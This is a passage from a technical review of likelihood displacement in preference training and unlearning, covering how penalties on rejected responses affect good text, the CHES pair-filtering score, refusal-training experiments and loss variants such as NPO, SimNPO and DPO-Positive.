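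Logging the probability of the preferred response does not show whether displacement is benign or catastrophic, because that depends on which responses gain probability. Suppose the preferred response to a dangerous request is one particular refusal, and its probability falls from 0.30 to 0.05. Other refusals had a combined probability of 0.50. If they rise to 0.80, the model refuses 85% of the time instead of 80%, and the displacement is benign. If they fall to 0.35, the model refuses only 40% of the time, and the displacement is catastrophic, even though the preferred response has the same log probability as in the benign case.

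The trainer therefore has to sample outputs on a fixed set of prompts before training and at each saved checkpoint, then read or classify them. Razin and colleagues used a separate model to classify outputs as refusals or non-refusals. They found that Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate dropped from 80.5% to 54.8%, in addition to the drop for Llama-3-8B-Instruct described earlier. The drops were similar on prompts held out of training.

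Refusal is an easy case because the outputs fall into two clear groups. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that it is generally difficult to describe which responses gain probability. They suggest that displacement is often benign when the goal is general helpfulness, since preference training has improved many models on standard tests. The inference is reasonable, but it does not show where the probability went in those models.

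If a model gives a harmful response once in 1,000 attempts, a set of 100 samples will contain no harmful responses about 90% of the time. The prompts should also include safe requests that resemble unsafe ones, because a higher refusal rate can mean that the model is refusing safe requests.

### Log benign and harmful tokens separately

Training should lower the log probability of a rejected response, so the total is a poor measure of damage. In the birthplace example, the answer began with a log probability of −1.12, of which the five benign tokens contributed −0.50 and "Kuwait City" −0.62. Suppose two training runs both bring the total down to −6.12. The first lowers the benign tokens to −0.60 and the place name to −5.52, while the second lowers them to −4.50 and −1.62. The first run has removed the fact, but the second has mostly damaged the sentence around it.

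This check requires a person or another model to label the tokens, which is simple for a name or an address but harder for reasoning. Deng and colleagues show a wrong answer to a question about how many odd primes are less than 30. The answer lists the primes correctly, then omits 29 from the final set and counts eight instead of nine. Most of the text before the omission is correct, and a trainer would want to know whether that text is losing probability.

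A benign token in a bad response can become less probable without harm, because the model predicts it after text that it should no longer write. The trainer should also log the probability of the same words in good responses, such as "was born in" in answers about authors the model should remember.

Comparing correct answers with matched wrong ones is also useful. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* does this on the extraction task, using well-formed answers that name the wrong section or company. The correct answers lost less probability than the wrong ones in all eight training runs. A correct answer's log probability can therefore fall while the model gets better at distinguishing it from the alternatives.

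### Take one update on one example

Logs show what a whole batch of training did, but not which examples caused it. To find out, a trainer can copy the model, take one update on a single example, and measure the change in the log probability of good responses. Deng and colleagues did this for GRPO. They had a model write eight attempts at each question, kept the questions with both right and wrong attempts, and computed

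$$\Delta(x)=\frac{1}{N^+}\sum_{i=1}^{N^+}\big[\log\pi_{\theta'}(y_i^+\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_i^+\mid x)\big]$$

where $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the parameters before and after the update, and $y_1^+,\dots,y_{N^+}^+$ are the right attempts at question $x$. They restored the original parameters before moving to the next question.

In a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the right attempts became less probable on a significant portion of the questions. In two Qwen models, the right attempts at many questions barely became more probable. Deng and colleagues call both outcomes lazy likelihood displacement. When they read the wrong attempts at the questions with the smallest gains, they found that some were nearly correct and others had the right answer in the wrong format. A trainer can therefore use the gain on each question to find examples where a whole-response penalty falls on good text.

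Such declines can build up over a run. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) describes training models to use outside tools, where correct responses became steadily less likely until training collapsed. A trainer cannot predict this from one update on a fresh copy, so it makes sense to repeat the test at later checkpoints. The score also covers only the responses the trainer chooses to measure. For safety training, these should include refusals of other dangerous requests and helpful answers to safe ones.

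### Train again without the penalty

None of these checks proves that the penalty caused the damage, because rewarding good responses also changes the model. The most direct test is to switch off the negative part of the loss and compare the results.

Deng and colleagues removed the penalty for single updates by setting all negative advantages to zero. Correct responses then gained much more on many questions, sometimes several times as much. But in Qwen-Math-1.5B, some gained less than they had with the penalty, so negative gradients do not always hold back good responses. Removing negative gradients for the whole run slightly reduced average accuracy, as described earlier.

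Comparing training with and without the penalty requires several runs of each. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* reports eight runs that differed only in their random seed and ended with accuracies between 48.8% and 76.9% on the sorting task. One run with the penalty and one without could easily differ by that much through chance. The paper also does not establish what caused the damage, because its loss combined a reward, a penalty and a term that kept preferred responses likely, and it did not test them separately.

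Removing the penalty also changes the size of the total update and how the model develops during training. Comparing runs with and without the penalty therefore shows its overall effect, but not when in the run that effect arose.

### Endpoint probing

In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) developed a method that separates the effects of the two parts of the loss within one run. They train a model to the end and record its responses to held-out prompts as endpoints. Then, at each saved checkpoint, they calculate whether a small update on either part would make those endpoints more or less likely.

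Let $L_{\text{end}}$ be the average negative log probability of the endpoints. The score for a loss $L$ at a checkpoint with parameters $\theta^{(t)}$ is the inner product of two gradients:

$$\delta(L;\theta^{(t)})=\nabla L_{\text{end}}(\theta^{(t)})^\top\,\nabla L(\theta^{(t)})$$

A positive score means that a small step to reduce $L$ also makes the endpoints more likely. Because gradients add, the score of the whole loss is the sum of the scores of its positive and negative parts. Suppose the endpoint gradient is (2, 1), the positive part's gradient is (1, 1), and the negative part's gradient is (−1, 0.5). The positive part then scores 3 and the negative part −1.5, so the whole loss scores 1.5 and the model moves toward the endpoints despite the penalty. In tests on two models, the score closely matched the effect of one gradient step.

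Wang and colleagues applied the technique to four training methods, including proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that gives each token its own advantage. For preference training they used UltraFeedback, a large set of preference pairs, and they took some endpoint prompts from a separate helpfulness dataset.

| Method | Models and task | Positive part | Negative part |
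| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NPO | Llama-3.2 1B and 3B, forgetting 5% of the TOFU authors | none | toward endpoints |
| DPO, prompts from UltraFeedback | Pythia-2.8B, preferences | toward | no clear effect |
| DPO, prompts from the other dataset | Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B, preferences | toward, later away | away, later toward |
| PPO | Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B, preferences | toward | away |
| GRPO | Gemma4-E4B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3-0.6B, tool use and mathematics | toward | away |

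Wang and colleagues also saw the reversal in DPO when the model generated new pairs during training, though they tried this only once. This suggests that the reversal does not depend on a fixed dataset.

Based on these results, they object to accounts that start from a single update, such as Ren and Sutherland's squeezing effect. They accept that such accounts describe a penalty acting alone. But they argue that in DPO, PPO and GRPO the penalty acts alongside rewards and the model keeps changing, so the effect of one step may not last over a whole run.

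The objection is a sound warning against extrapolation, but the scores do not refute squeezing. Squeezing is about the most likely token at each position, while the endpoints are complete responses from the finished model. A penalty could raise the probability of the top tokens at every step without making those responses more likely. Ren and Sutherland also saw the top tokens gain probability over eight epochs of DPO, although their measurement did not separate the penalty's effect from the reward's.

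The score does not measure quality either. If a run ends in gibberish, updates toward gibberish get positive scores. A negative score also does not prove harm. In separate tests, Wang and colleagues removed the negative part of DPO early in training and the positive part late in training, when each had a negative score. Both changes lowered the win rate, and they conclude that each part can usefully restrain the other. They also suggest that the penalty in PPO and GRPO keeps the model exploring alternatives. This explanation fits the scores but is unproven.

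### Changing the balance during training

Wang and colleagues used these findings to design stage-aware methods, which change the strength of the penalty as training proceeds. Their version of DPO minimizes

$$L_{\text{cDPO}}=2(1-\lambda_t)\,L^+ + 2\lambda_t\,L^-$$

where $L^+$ and $L^-$ are the positive and negative parts. The weight $\lambda_t$ rises from 0 to 1 between two chosen steps, so training can begin with rewards alone and end with penalties alone. A constant value of one half gives ordinary DPO. For PPO and GRPO, they left the positive part unchanged and multiplied the negative part by a factor that was constant, dipped periodically or, in GRPO only, rose as the model solved more questions on every attempt.

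Stage-aware schedules produced large gains in DPO. Qwen3-1.7B beat its starting model in 72.1% of comparisons after ordinary DPO and in 83.6% to 87.9% with stage-aware schedules. Llama3-8B did so in 67.1% after ordinary DPO and in 69.5% to 77.5% with the schedules. GPT-5.5 judged the answers, and Wang and colleagues did not correct for length, so a preference for longer answers could explain part of the gain.

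The stage-aware versions of PPO and GRPO also scored higher in every setting, but some of the selected changes were tiny. For Gemma4-E4B, the schedule never weakened the penalty by more than 0.1%, so it is doubtful that the schedule caused the improvement.

The DPO schedule is also hard to reconcile with the finding that removing either part lowered the win rate, since the schedule can remove each part in turn. The gradual transition and the doubled weights may explain the difference. A final stage of penalties alone is a particular concern for safety training because no reward offsets them. Wang and colleagues did not test whether their models still refused dangerous requests.

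## Choosing which pairs to train on

A trainer can prevent some of this damage by leaving out the preference pairs most likely to cause it. The main evidence comes from the experiment in which refusal training made two models refuse less often. Razin and colleagues traced the failure to pairs whose two responses were too similar, and devised a score for finding such pairs before training.

### Refusal training that reduced refusals

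In the experiment, Razin and colleagues trained two small chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to refuse more unsafe requests. Both models already refused most of them. The researchers took 435 requests from SORRY-Bench, a test of whether models refuse unsafe requests, and used about 370 for training. Each model wrote two answers to every request, and a judge model classified each answer as a refusal or a non-refusal. If only one answer was a refusal, it became the preferred answer. Otherwise, a reward model, which scores answers for quality, chose between them. Each model then trained on its own pairs for one epoch of DPO.

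Refusal rates fell after training, by about 26 percentage points for Gemma and 41 for Llama. Most of the pairs contained two refusals because the models had refused so often at the start. In one of Llama's pairs, the user requested an email recruiting retired women to a pyramid scheme. Both answers declined and offered other help, in slightly different words. After training, Llama wrote the email.

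A pair of refusals contains no example of the behavior the trainer wants to prevent, so DPO only rewards one refusal and penalizes the other. Choosing at random between answers of the same kind gave similar results, so the reward model's preferences did not cause the problem.

Razin and colleagues also trained the models on only the pairs with two refusals and, separately, on only the pairs with two non-refusals. Refusal rates dropped both times. The second drop is less surprising, since the preferred response in those pairs is an unsafe answer.

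For each model, Razin and colleagues chose the largest learning rate that kept training stable, which was 50 times the rate in their tests on general preference data. A lower rate might do less harm.

### From gradients to a similarity score

Under gradient entanglement, a preferred response loses probability when the inner product of the two responses' gradients exceeds the squared norm of its own gradient. Razin and colleagues worked out these quantities for a simplified model, in which training can move every hidden embedding and every unembedding vector freely. The part of the gradient that belongs to the unembeddings is then a sum over the positions in the response:

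$$\nabla_W\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_k (e_{y_k}-p_k)\,h_k^\top$$

Here $h_k$ is the hidden embedding from which the model predicts token $k$, and $p_k$ lists the probability it gives each token in the vocabulary. The list $e_{y_k}$ has a 1 for the token that comes next and a 0 for every other token, so $e_{y_k}-p_k$ is the prediction error.

The inner product of two such gradients has one term for every pair of positions. Each term multiplies the similarity of the two prediction errors by the similarity of the two hidden embeddings. Write $h^w_k$ for the hidden embeddings of the preferred response and $h^l_j$ for those of the rejected one. The theorem for multi-token responses states that the preferred response's log probability falls faster, or rises more slowly, the larger this quantity is:

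$$\sum_k\sum_j \alpha^-_{kj}\,\langle h^w_k,h^l_j\rangle-\sum_k\sum_j\alpha^+_{kj}\,\langle h^w_k,h^w_j\rangle$$

The coefficient $\alpha^-_{kj}$ is the inner product of the prediction errors at position $k$ of the preferred response and position $j$ of the rejected one. The coefficient $\alpha^+_{kj}$ is the same inner product for two positions in the preferred response. Both lie between −2 and 2. The full theorem also includes the unembedding terms from the single-token case, applied to the first token of each response, and a term that never lowers the preferred response's probability.

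Across three models and two datasets, over 69% of the coefficients were positive on average. Razin and colleagues therefore replaced all of them with 1. The double sums then collapse into the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\lVert H_w\rVert^2,\qquad H_w=\sum_k h^w_k,\quad H_l=\sum_j h^l_j$$

A higher score predicts more displacement. The score depends on both the model and the text, and computing it takes one pass of the model over the dataset and no training.

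Replacing the coefficients with 1 is crude, partly because nearly a third of them are negative. It also ignores their size. A confident correct prediction has a small error, so its true coefficient is close to zero. Suppose a word appears in both responses with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.85, and the same single alternative has the remaining probability in each. The coefficient is 0.015. If the word's probability is 0.10 in both, the coefficient is 1.62. CHES weights the two cases equally, so it gives too much weight to predictable grammar.

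### A worked example and the length problem

Suppose hidden embeddings have two dimensions and the preferred response is a two-token refusal with embeddings (1, 1) and (3, 0). Their sum is (4, 1), whose squared norm is 17. The table uses invented vectors to compare this refusal with three possible rejected responses. These also start with (1, 1), because the first embedding depends only on the prompt.

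| Rejected response | Tokens | Embeddings after the first | Sum | CHES | Length-normalized CHES |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Another refusal | 2 | (3, 1) | (4, 2) | 1 | 0.25 |
| Short unsafe answer | 2 | (0, 3) | (1, 4) | −9 | −2.25 |
| Long unsafe answer | 6 | (0, 3) five times | (1, 16) | 3 | −2.58 |

For the other refusal, the inner product is 4 × 4 + 1 × 2 = 18, and subtracting 17 gives 1. The short unsafe answer points in a different direction and scores −9. The long unsafe answer scores 3, higher than the other refusal, but only because its sum includes more tokens.

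Real models have the same bias. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, over 99% of the inner products between the two responses' hidden embeddings were positive, so each extra token in a rejected response tends to raise the score. In one of Gemma-2B's highest-scoring pairs, the preferred response was a 268-token tutorial on braiding hair and the rejected one was a 564-token tutorial. In one of Llama's lowest-scoring pairs, the preferred response was a 508-token recipe for crab bisque and the rejected one was a 16-token answer without a recipe.

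A filter based on this score would therefore favor pairs with long preferred responses, and the model might learn to write at length. For the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues used a normalized version that compares average embeddings instead of sums:

$$\overline{\text{CHES}}=\frac{\langle H_w,H_l\rangle}{|y_w|\,|y_l|}-\frac{\lVert H_w\rVert^2}{|y_w|^2}$$

In the example, this correction puts both unsafe answers well below the refusal. Its drawback is that the theorem sums over all positions, so a long rejected response may actually cause more displacement.

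### Testing the prediction

Razin and colleagues tested the original score on 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and on AlpacaFarm, a dataset with 9,691 pairs ranked by people. They ranked the pairs by CHES and took 512 around each of five points in the ranking, from the lowest scores to the highest. They then trained OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B on each subset separately.

On UltraFeedback, the higher the pairs scored, the more log probability the preferred responses lost. This ordering held exactly in every model, and with the lowest-scoring pairs the preferred responses gained log probability. Results were similar on AlpacaFarm and with IPO, another preference loss.

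Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one response into the other, did not predict displacement here, although earlier work had attributed displacement to pairs with a small edit distance. In most of the subsets chosen by edit distance, the preferred responses became more probable, and the few declines were minor. The similarity of the two responses' last hidden embeddings did not predict displacement either. A trainer therefore cannot rely on wording alone to find risky pairs.

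The experiment is strong evidence that CHES predicts displacement, but weaker evidence for the explanation. Razin and colleagues did not compare the score with a simple difference in length, which might predict much of the same pattern. They also measured how much probability the preferred responses lost, but not whether the responses that gained it were worse.

### Three repairs for the refusal data

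Razin and colleagues tried three ways to repair the refusal training. They kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest normalized scores, added a supervised term that directly rewards the preferred response, or replaced the models' own answers with human-labeled answers from a varied set of models. The table shows the average change in the log probability of preferred responses.

| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
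| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | fell sharply |
| DPO on the lowest-scoring 5% | −45.7 | −27.7 | rose |
| DPO with a supervised term | +20.2 | +28.6 | did not fall |
| DPO on human-labeled responses | +54.6 | +24.9 | did not fall |

Filtering raised refusal rates more than the supervised term did, although the preferred responses still lost a great deal of probability. Much of that probability must have gone to other refusals, which makes the displacement largely benign. Choosing between the two methods by the log probability of preferred responses would have favored the supervised term, even though it was less effective.

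Pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals tended to have higher normalized scores than pairs with one of each. As a result, the filter mostly selected pairs in which the preferred response was a refusal and the rejected one was unsafe.

The comparison is less clean because the smaller set also meant less training. Five percent of the training data is only about 18 pairs, so with the reported batch size of 32, one epoch is a single update, compared with about twelve for the full set. Less training could explain why refusals did not collapse, although it would not explain why they became more common. A run on 18 randomly chosen pairs would have helped to separate the effect of choosing pairs from the effect of training less. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs, or about 55, also worked, but refusal rates dropped again when more were kept.

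Training on the human-labeled data differed from the original training in several ways: every pair contained a refusal and a non-refusal, the responses came from many models, and the learning rate was five times lower. The experiment therefore cannot show that the variety of models caused the difference in results.

### How much the filter can do

Filtering by CHES discards at least 85% of the data in the one safety setting where it has worked. That is practical when the model can easily generate more pairs, but not when people have written or labeled every response. The evidence is also limited to models with 2 billion and 8 billion parameters that were trained only to refuse. The filtered models refused more unsafe requests, but Razin and colleagues did not try to preserve helpfulness, so the models may also have refused more safe ones.

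The filter also keeps or drops whole pairs, so it cannot protect benign tokens inside a pair it keeps, such as the ordinary grammar in rejected instructions for fraud. It mainly prevents training from penalizing refusals, which is valuable but solves a different problem.

For refusal training, a trainer may not need the CHES score. The judge model has already classified each answer, so the trainer could drop every pair whose answers are the same kind. This rule is untested on the two models' own answers, but it follows from the pairs the filter selected. CHES is more useful where responses don't fall into clear groups.

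Razin and colleagues left open whether the filter would help with general instruction following. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* by training Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback. A judge model compared the resulting answers with GPT-4-Turbo's on the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval 2. The length-controlled win rate adjusts for the judge's tendency to favor longer answers.

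| Training | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before preference training | 3.73% | 10.19% |
| DPO on all pairs | 9.37% | 16.77% |
| DPO, CHES filter keeps 90% | 8.13% | 13.91% |
| DPO, CHES filter keeps 50% | 6.16% | 11.93% |
| MixDPO, described below | 14.42% | 36.65% |

Removing 10% of the pairs made little difference, given a standard error of about 1.3 points for DPO. Removing half appears to have reduced the benefit of training. This fits the view that displacement is often harmless in general preference training, where filtering to prevent it may discard useful examples. Scoring 60,000 pairs took 50 minutes on eight H100 processors, while training took 40 minutes.

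### Selecting pairs by score or difficulty

Many developers already filter pairs by the gap between the two responses' quality scores. The *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) describes 98,273 pairs with a minimum gap of 2 points. *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale* (2026), which trains models to reframe how people explain events, requires a gap of at least 0.5 and drops pairs whose wording is nearly identical. *P$^2$-DPO* (2026) describes a milder filter for image-and-text models. It removes outliers in fluency and in the gap between the two responses' log probabilities, and keeps about 95% of the pairs.

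Two responses can differ in quality score without differing in meaning. For example, a polite refusal and a rude one get different scores but have the same effect on safety. Pang and colleagues found that pairs with larger score gaps tended to have more similar embeddings, though they suspect this reflects a weakness in their embedding model. A filter on wording also has a problem, because it keeps pairs of refusals that have the same meaning but use different words.

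Researchers also disagree about whether to keep easy or difficult pairs. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) calls a pair difficult if its loss stays high for a model that has not trained on it. Its method, Selective DPO, keeps the easier half and beat the other methods in the paper's tests. Swapping the labels on the most difficult 40% of pairs helped only slightly, so most of those pairs were probably not labeling errors. Larger models also benefited from the difficult pairs.

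*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) recommends nearly the reverse. Its method keeps the pairs that an already preference-trained model separates least. The two recommendations use different measures of difficulty and may suit different models. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) argues that a pair's value depends on the model, the training settings and the loss as well as the data. Beyond the data, CHES takes at least the model into account.

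Selective DPO's results have also been hard to reproduce in another setting. When Pang and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, its length-controlled win rate was 3.25%, compared with 19.53% for ordinary DPO.

The paper's own method, MixDPO, keeps the difficult pairs but doesn't penalize their rejected responses. It first applies DPO to pairs with a rating gap of at least 0.5, from the largest gap to the smallest. For the other 7,387 pairs in UltraFeedback, it then trains the model only to write the preferred response. Skipping this last stage lowered the length-controlled win rate, so the preferred responses in the difficult pairs were still useful as examples.

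The gains depend heavily on the cutoff. Raising it from 0.5 to 1 cut the length-controlled win rate from 14.42% to 6.48%, below ordinary DPO. On Arena-Hard, MixDPO won 16.6% of comparisons and DPO won 20.4%. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) takes a related approach, using a separate gradient-free method for pairs with small gaps. Neither result shows how well these methods preserve refusals.

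### Building distinct pairs for safety training

*More is Less* (2025) reports evidence against collecting answers from many models for safety training with DPO. Pairs that a model had generated itself gave consistently better protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals, than pairs with responses from other sources. Using a stronger model's answers as the preferred responses was especially harmful. The training loss fell quickly in runs that paired outside responses with the model's own, but the resulting models were less safe.

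*More is Less* suggests that the models learned superficial patterns. If every preferred response comes from one model and every rejected response from another, the trained model can tell them apart by style alone. In Razin and colleagues' human-labeled data, preferred and rejected responses came from the same varied set of models, so style was a less reliable clue. This may explain why the two findings differ, although no experiment has tested it directly.

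*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a study of safety training in Hausa, gives indirect support for pairing refusals with unsafe answers. DPO on such pairs kept the refusal rate for harmful requests at 100% and reduced wrongful refusals of safe requests to 11%. But the judge rated 94–95% of the refusals as low quality. After supervised training alone, 32% or 45% of responses to harmful requests were rated medium or high, depending on the training data. DPO may have shifted probability from fluent refusals to clumsy ones, a change that the refusal rate does not measure.

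A trainer can get pairs of distinct answers from the model itself by sampling more answers to each request. Suppose a model refuses a request 90% of the time and answers unsafely otherwise. Two samples will include one refusal and one unsafe answer only 18% of the time, while sixteen samples will include at least one of each about 81% of the time. The trainer can then pair a refusal with an unsafe answer and discard the rest. Razin and colleagues suggest using CHES to choose distinct pairs from the samples, but they did not test this use.

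Training pairs can also conflict with each other. For single-token responses, Razin and colleagues proved that a preferred response loses more probability if it is the rejected response to another prompt with a similar hidden embedding. Stock refusals are prone to this because the same sentence can be preferred in one pair and rejected in another. Dropping pairs in which both responses are refusals removes the conflict among unsafe requests. The conflict can return if a trainer penalizes refusals of safe requests to limit over-refusal, especially if the model represents those requests much like unsafe ones.

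## Limiting the penalty and adding a positive target

Even with carefully chosen pairs, the penalty falls on every token of each rejected response. Changing the loss can reduce the harm by limiting how far the penalty lowers a response's probability or by rewarding text that should stay probable. Gradient ascent does neither, and its failures show why both are useful.

### How gradient ascent collapses

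Zhang and colleagues ran gradient ascent on Llama-2-7B-chat for ten epochs to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the invented authors in TOFU. They measured model utility and forget quality, which is the p-value of a statistical test for differences between the unlearned model and one never trained on the forget set. They count a value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. A model can fail this test by forgetting too much, because a model never trained on an author still answers in fluent sentences with wrong details.

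When the model had to forget 1% of the authors, forget quality peaked at the sixth training step and then dropped sharply. With 5% or 10%, it rose briefly without reaching 0.05 and then fell to almost zero. Adding ordinary training on the retain set did not prevent these declines. Stopping early helps, but the best time to stop varied between cases with no clear pattern.

The collapse happens because the loss has no lower bound. Gradient ascent minimizes the log probability of an answer, which goes to minus infinity as the probability approaches zero. Cutting the probability from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the loss by 6.9, and cutting it to one in a billion lowers it by another 6.9. As shown earlier, the push on each token also grows as the token becomes less probable.

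Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a simple classifier, gradient ascent moves the parameters away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while under NPO the distance grows only with the logarithm of that number. *Stable Forgetting* (2025) proves that gradient ascent can also make a neural network's weights and gradients grow without bound. Its remedy is to pass the newly trained weights through a bounded function, which limits the parameters themselves.

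### NPO's fading penalty

The gradient of the NPO loss is the gradient of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight:

$$w(x,y)=\frac{2\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^\beta}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^\beta+\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^\beta}=\frac{2}{1+e^{-\beta g(y)}}$$

As before, $g(y)$ is the change in the response's log probability since training began. With $\beta=0.1$, the weight shrinks as follows.

| Fall in log probability | Weight |
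| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.54 |
| 20 | 0.24 |
| 50 | 0.01 |

With a smaller $\beta$, the penalty fades later, and as $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent. In the TOFU tests, forget quality under NPO rose and then stayed level instead of collapsing.

The main limitation is that one weight applies to the whole response. In the birthplace example, "Kuwait City" started with a probability of 54%. Suppose the log probability of the full answer has fallen by 20. If the place name accounts for 18 of that, the model is almost certain not to name the city, and the penalty should weaken. If the five benign words account for 18 and the place name for only 2, the benign wording has become very unlikely, but the place name still has a probability of 7% after the opening words. The weight is 0.24 in both cases, so training reduces the penalty on benign and harmful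 tokens alike.

Length matters too, because an answer's log probability is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities. If a drop of 20 is spread evenly, each token in a 50-token answer loses about a third of its probability, while each token in a five-token answer loses 98%.

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, point out two further weaknesses. Every response starts with a weight of 1, so NPO offers little protection in the first steps. An answer that the model barely remembered must also fall as far as one it knew well before the penalty fades. Their alternative, SimNPO, drops the reference model and uses the average log probability per token. In its usual form the weight is

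$$w_{\text{SimNPO}}=\frac{1}{|y|}\cdot\frac{2\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{\beta/|y|}}{1+\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{\beta/|y|}}$$

An answer that is already unlikely therefore gets a small weight from the start.

The evidence on SimNPO's side effects conflicts. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) found that models trained with SimNPO often drift far from the original and lose much of their utility, even with a retain term. But *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared unlearning methods on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and found that SimNPO kept a utility of 0.59, while NPO kept only 0.30. SimNPO also forgot less there, so the disagreement may partly reflect how strongly each run pushed the model to forget.

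*BLADE* (2026) replaces the gradual fading with a hard cutoff for each token. Its loss pushes the model toward uncertainty about the next token, and the gradient becomes exactly zero once that uncertainty passes a set threshold, so the penalty doesn't stop for all tokens at once. But the threshold alone doesn't separate place names from grammatical words. If the loss covers a whole answer, it will also make the model less certain of a word like "was" where it had predicted it confidently.

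### Training on the retain set

Most unlearning methods add a retain loss, which is ordinary training on the retain set $D_R$:

$$L=L_{\text{forget}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_R}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the term. Zhang and colleagues varied $\lambda$ from 0 to 5 while using NPO to forget 10% of the authors. Model utility rose throughout. Forget quality also rose until $\lambda$ reached 2, then declined, possibly because the penalty had become too weak by comparison.

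They suggest that the retain loss preserves the sentence patterns that all the answers share, while NPO removes the facts. The retain set would then work as a rough substitute for a token mask. Their sample outputs fit this explanation, since the answers are fluent but contain the wrong names and details. This substitute should work less well when the retain set contains few sentences like those in the forget set.

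The best balance depends on how much the model has to forget. Forgetting half of the authors worked with $\lambda=5$ and forgetting 90% with $\lambda=12$. Both runs kept utility above 0.55.

A trainer can also supply a positive target for the forget questions themselves, such as "I don't know". In the same TOFU experiments, models trained this way often gave that answer to commonsense questions too. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025) also adds safe answers to redirect gradient ascent. If those answers are very similar to each other, they could cause the same problem.

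### What the model still remembers

A limited penalty can leave the unwanted knowledge easy to recover. Yin and colleagues applied 14 unlearning methods to TOFU, then briefly trained each resulting model on 20 examples from the forget set and asked it about the others. The overlap between the models' answers and the original answers averaged 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.35 for NPO and averaged 0.41 for seven variants meant to make NPO more robust.

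In models of three sizes, they also compared the probability of the correct token with that of its strongest competitor at the most uncertain position in each answer. In 41 of 42 combinations of method and size, the correct token did better against its competitor than it did in a model not trained on the forget set. They attribute this partly to fading penalties. Once the penalty on an answer fades, the retain loss keeps the answer's probability from falling further, because the forget and retain questions have similar wording. Fading cannot be the whole explanation, because models trained with several methods whose penalties do not fade also recovered the answers.

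The proposed remedy adds a penalty that stays active until the correct token has dropped far enough relative to competing tokens. It lowered the average overlap score after retraining from 0.41 to 0.18, but model utility also fell, from 0.27 to 0.11. Much of that loss was specific to TOFU. In the two larger models, scores on a general knowledge test stayed within 0.03 of their previous level for 11 of the 14 methods. For private data, a trainer may accept the loss of utility if outsiders can retrain the model. If outsiders can only send it questions, a penalty that fades may be enough.

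### Rewarding the preferred response

In preference training, the simplest positive target is the preferred response. A supervised term rewards it directly:

$$L=L_{\text{DPO}}-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big]$$

The total weight on raising the preferred response is then $\beta\,\sigma\big(\beta[g(y_l)-g(y_w)]\big)+\alpha$. The first term, from DPO, never exceeds $\beta$ and shrinks as the gap $g(y_w)-g(y_l)$ widens, while the supervised term $\alpha$ stays constant. With the common settings $\beta=0.1$ and $\alpha=1$, the supervised term is at least ten times as large, as Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) note in *Rethinking DPO*.

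In a small Qwen model trained for 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback, ordinary DPO lowered the probability of both the preferred and the rejected responses. With the supervised term, the probability of the preferred responses approached 1 and the model moved far from the reference model. Training for that many epochs exaggerates the effect, but the term clearly can turn preference training into imitation of a fixed set of answers. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) found that the quality of preferred responses affects DPO's results more than the quality of rejected ones. Poor preferred responses would presumably do even more harm with a supervised term.

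The term also protects only the text it rewards. It did not prevent the capability loss in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, and in the refusal experiment it helped less than filtering the pairs.

**DPO-Positive**, a method that Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds a positive push only when the preferred response has lost probability. Cho and colleagues give its formula, which in the notation used here is

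$$L_{\text{DPOP}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[g(y_w)-g(y_l)-\lambda\max(0,-g(y_w))\big]\Big)\Big]$$

If the preferred response is at least as probable as under the reference model, the last term is zero and the loss is the same as in DPO. Below that level, the reward for the preferred response becomes $1+\lambda$ times as strong as the penalty on the rejected one.

The method was motivated by pairs of nearly identical responses, where DPO can lower the probability of both. In *A Gradient Analysis Framework for Rewarding Good and Penalizing Bad Examples*, Tuan and Wang (2024) use an approximation in which DPO makes the shared words more likely in both responses while the rejected response is more probable, and less likely once the preferred response becomes more probable. Their example, "I'm doing great today" and "I'm doing great yesterday", does not illustrate this well, because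 its shared words all come before the difference, where the reward and the penalty cancel.

In the earlier example of "Positive sentiment" and "Negative sentiment", DPO changed the logit of "sentiment" by 0.05 − 0.15 = −0.10. If the preferred response has already lost probability, DPO-Positive with $\lambda=5$ increases the reward from 0.05 to 0.30, so the net change becomes 0.30 − 0.15 = +0.15.

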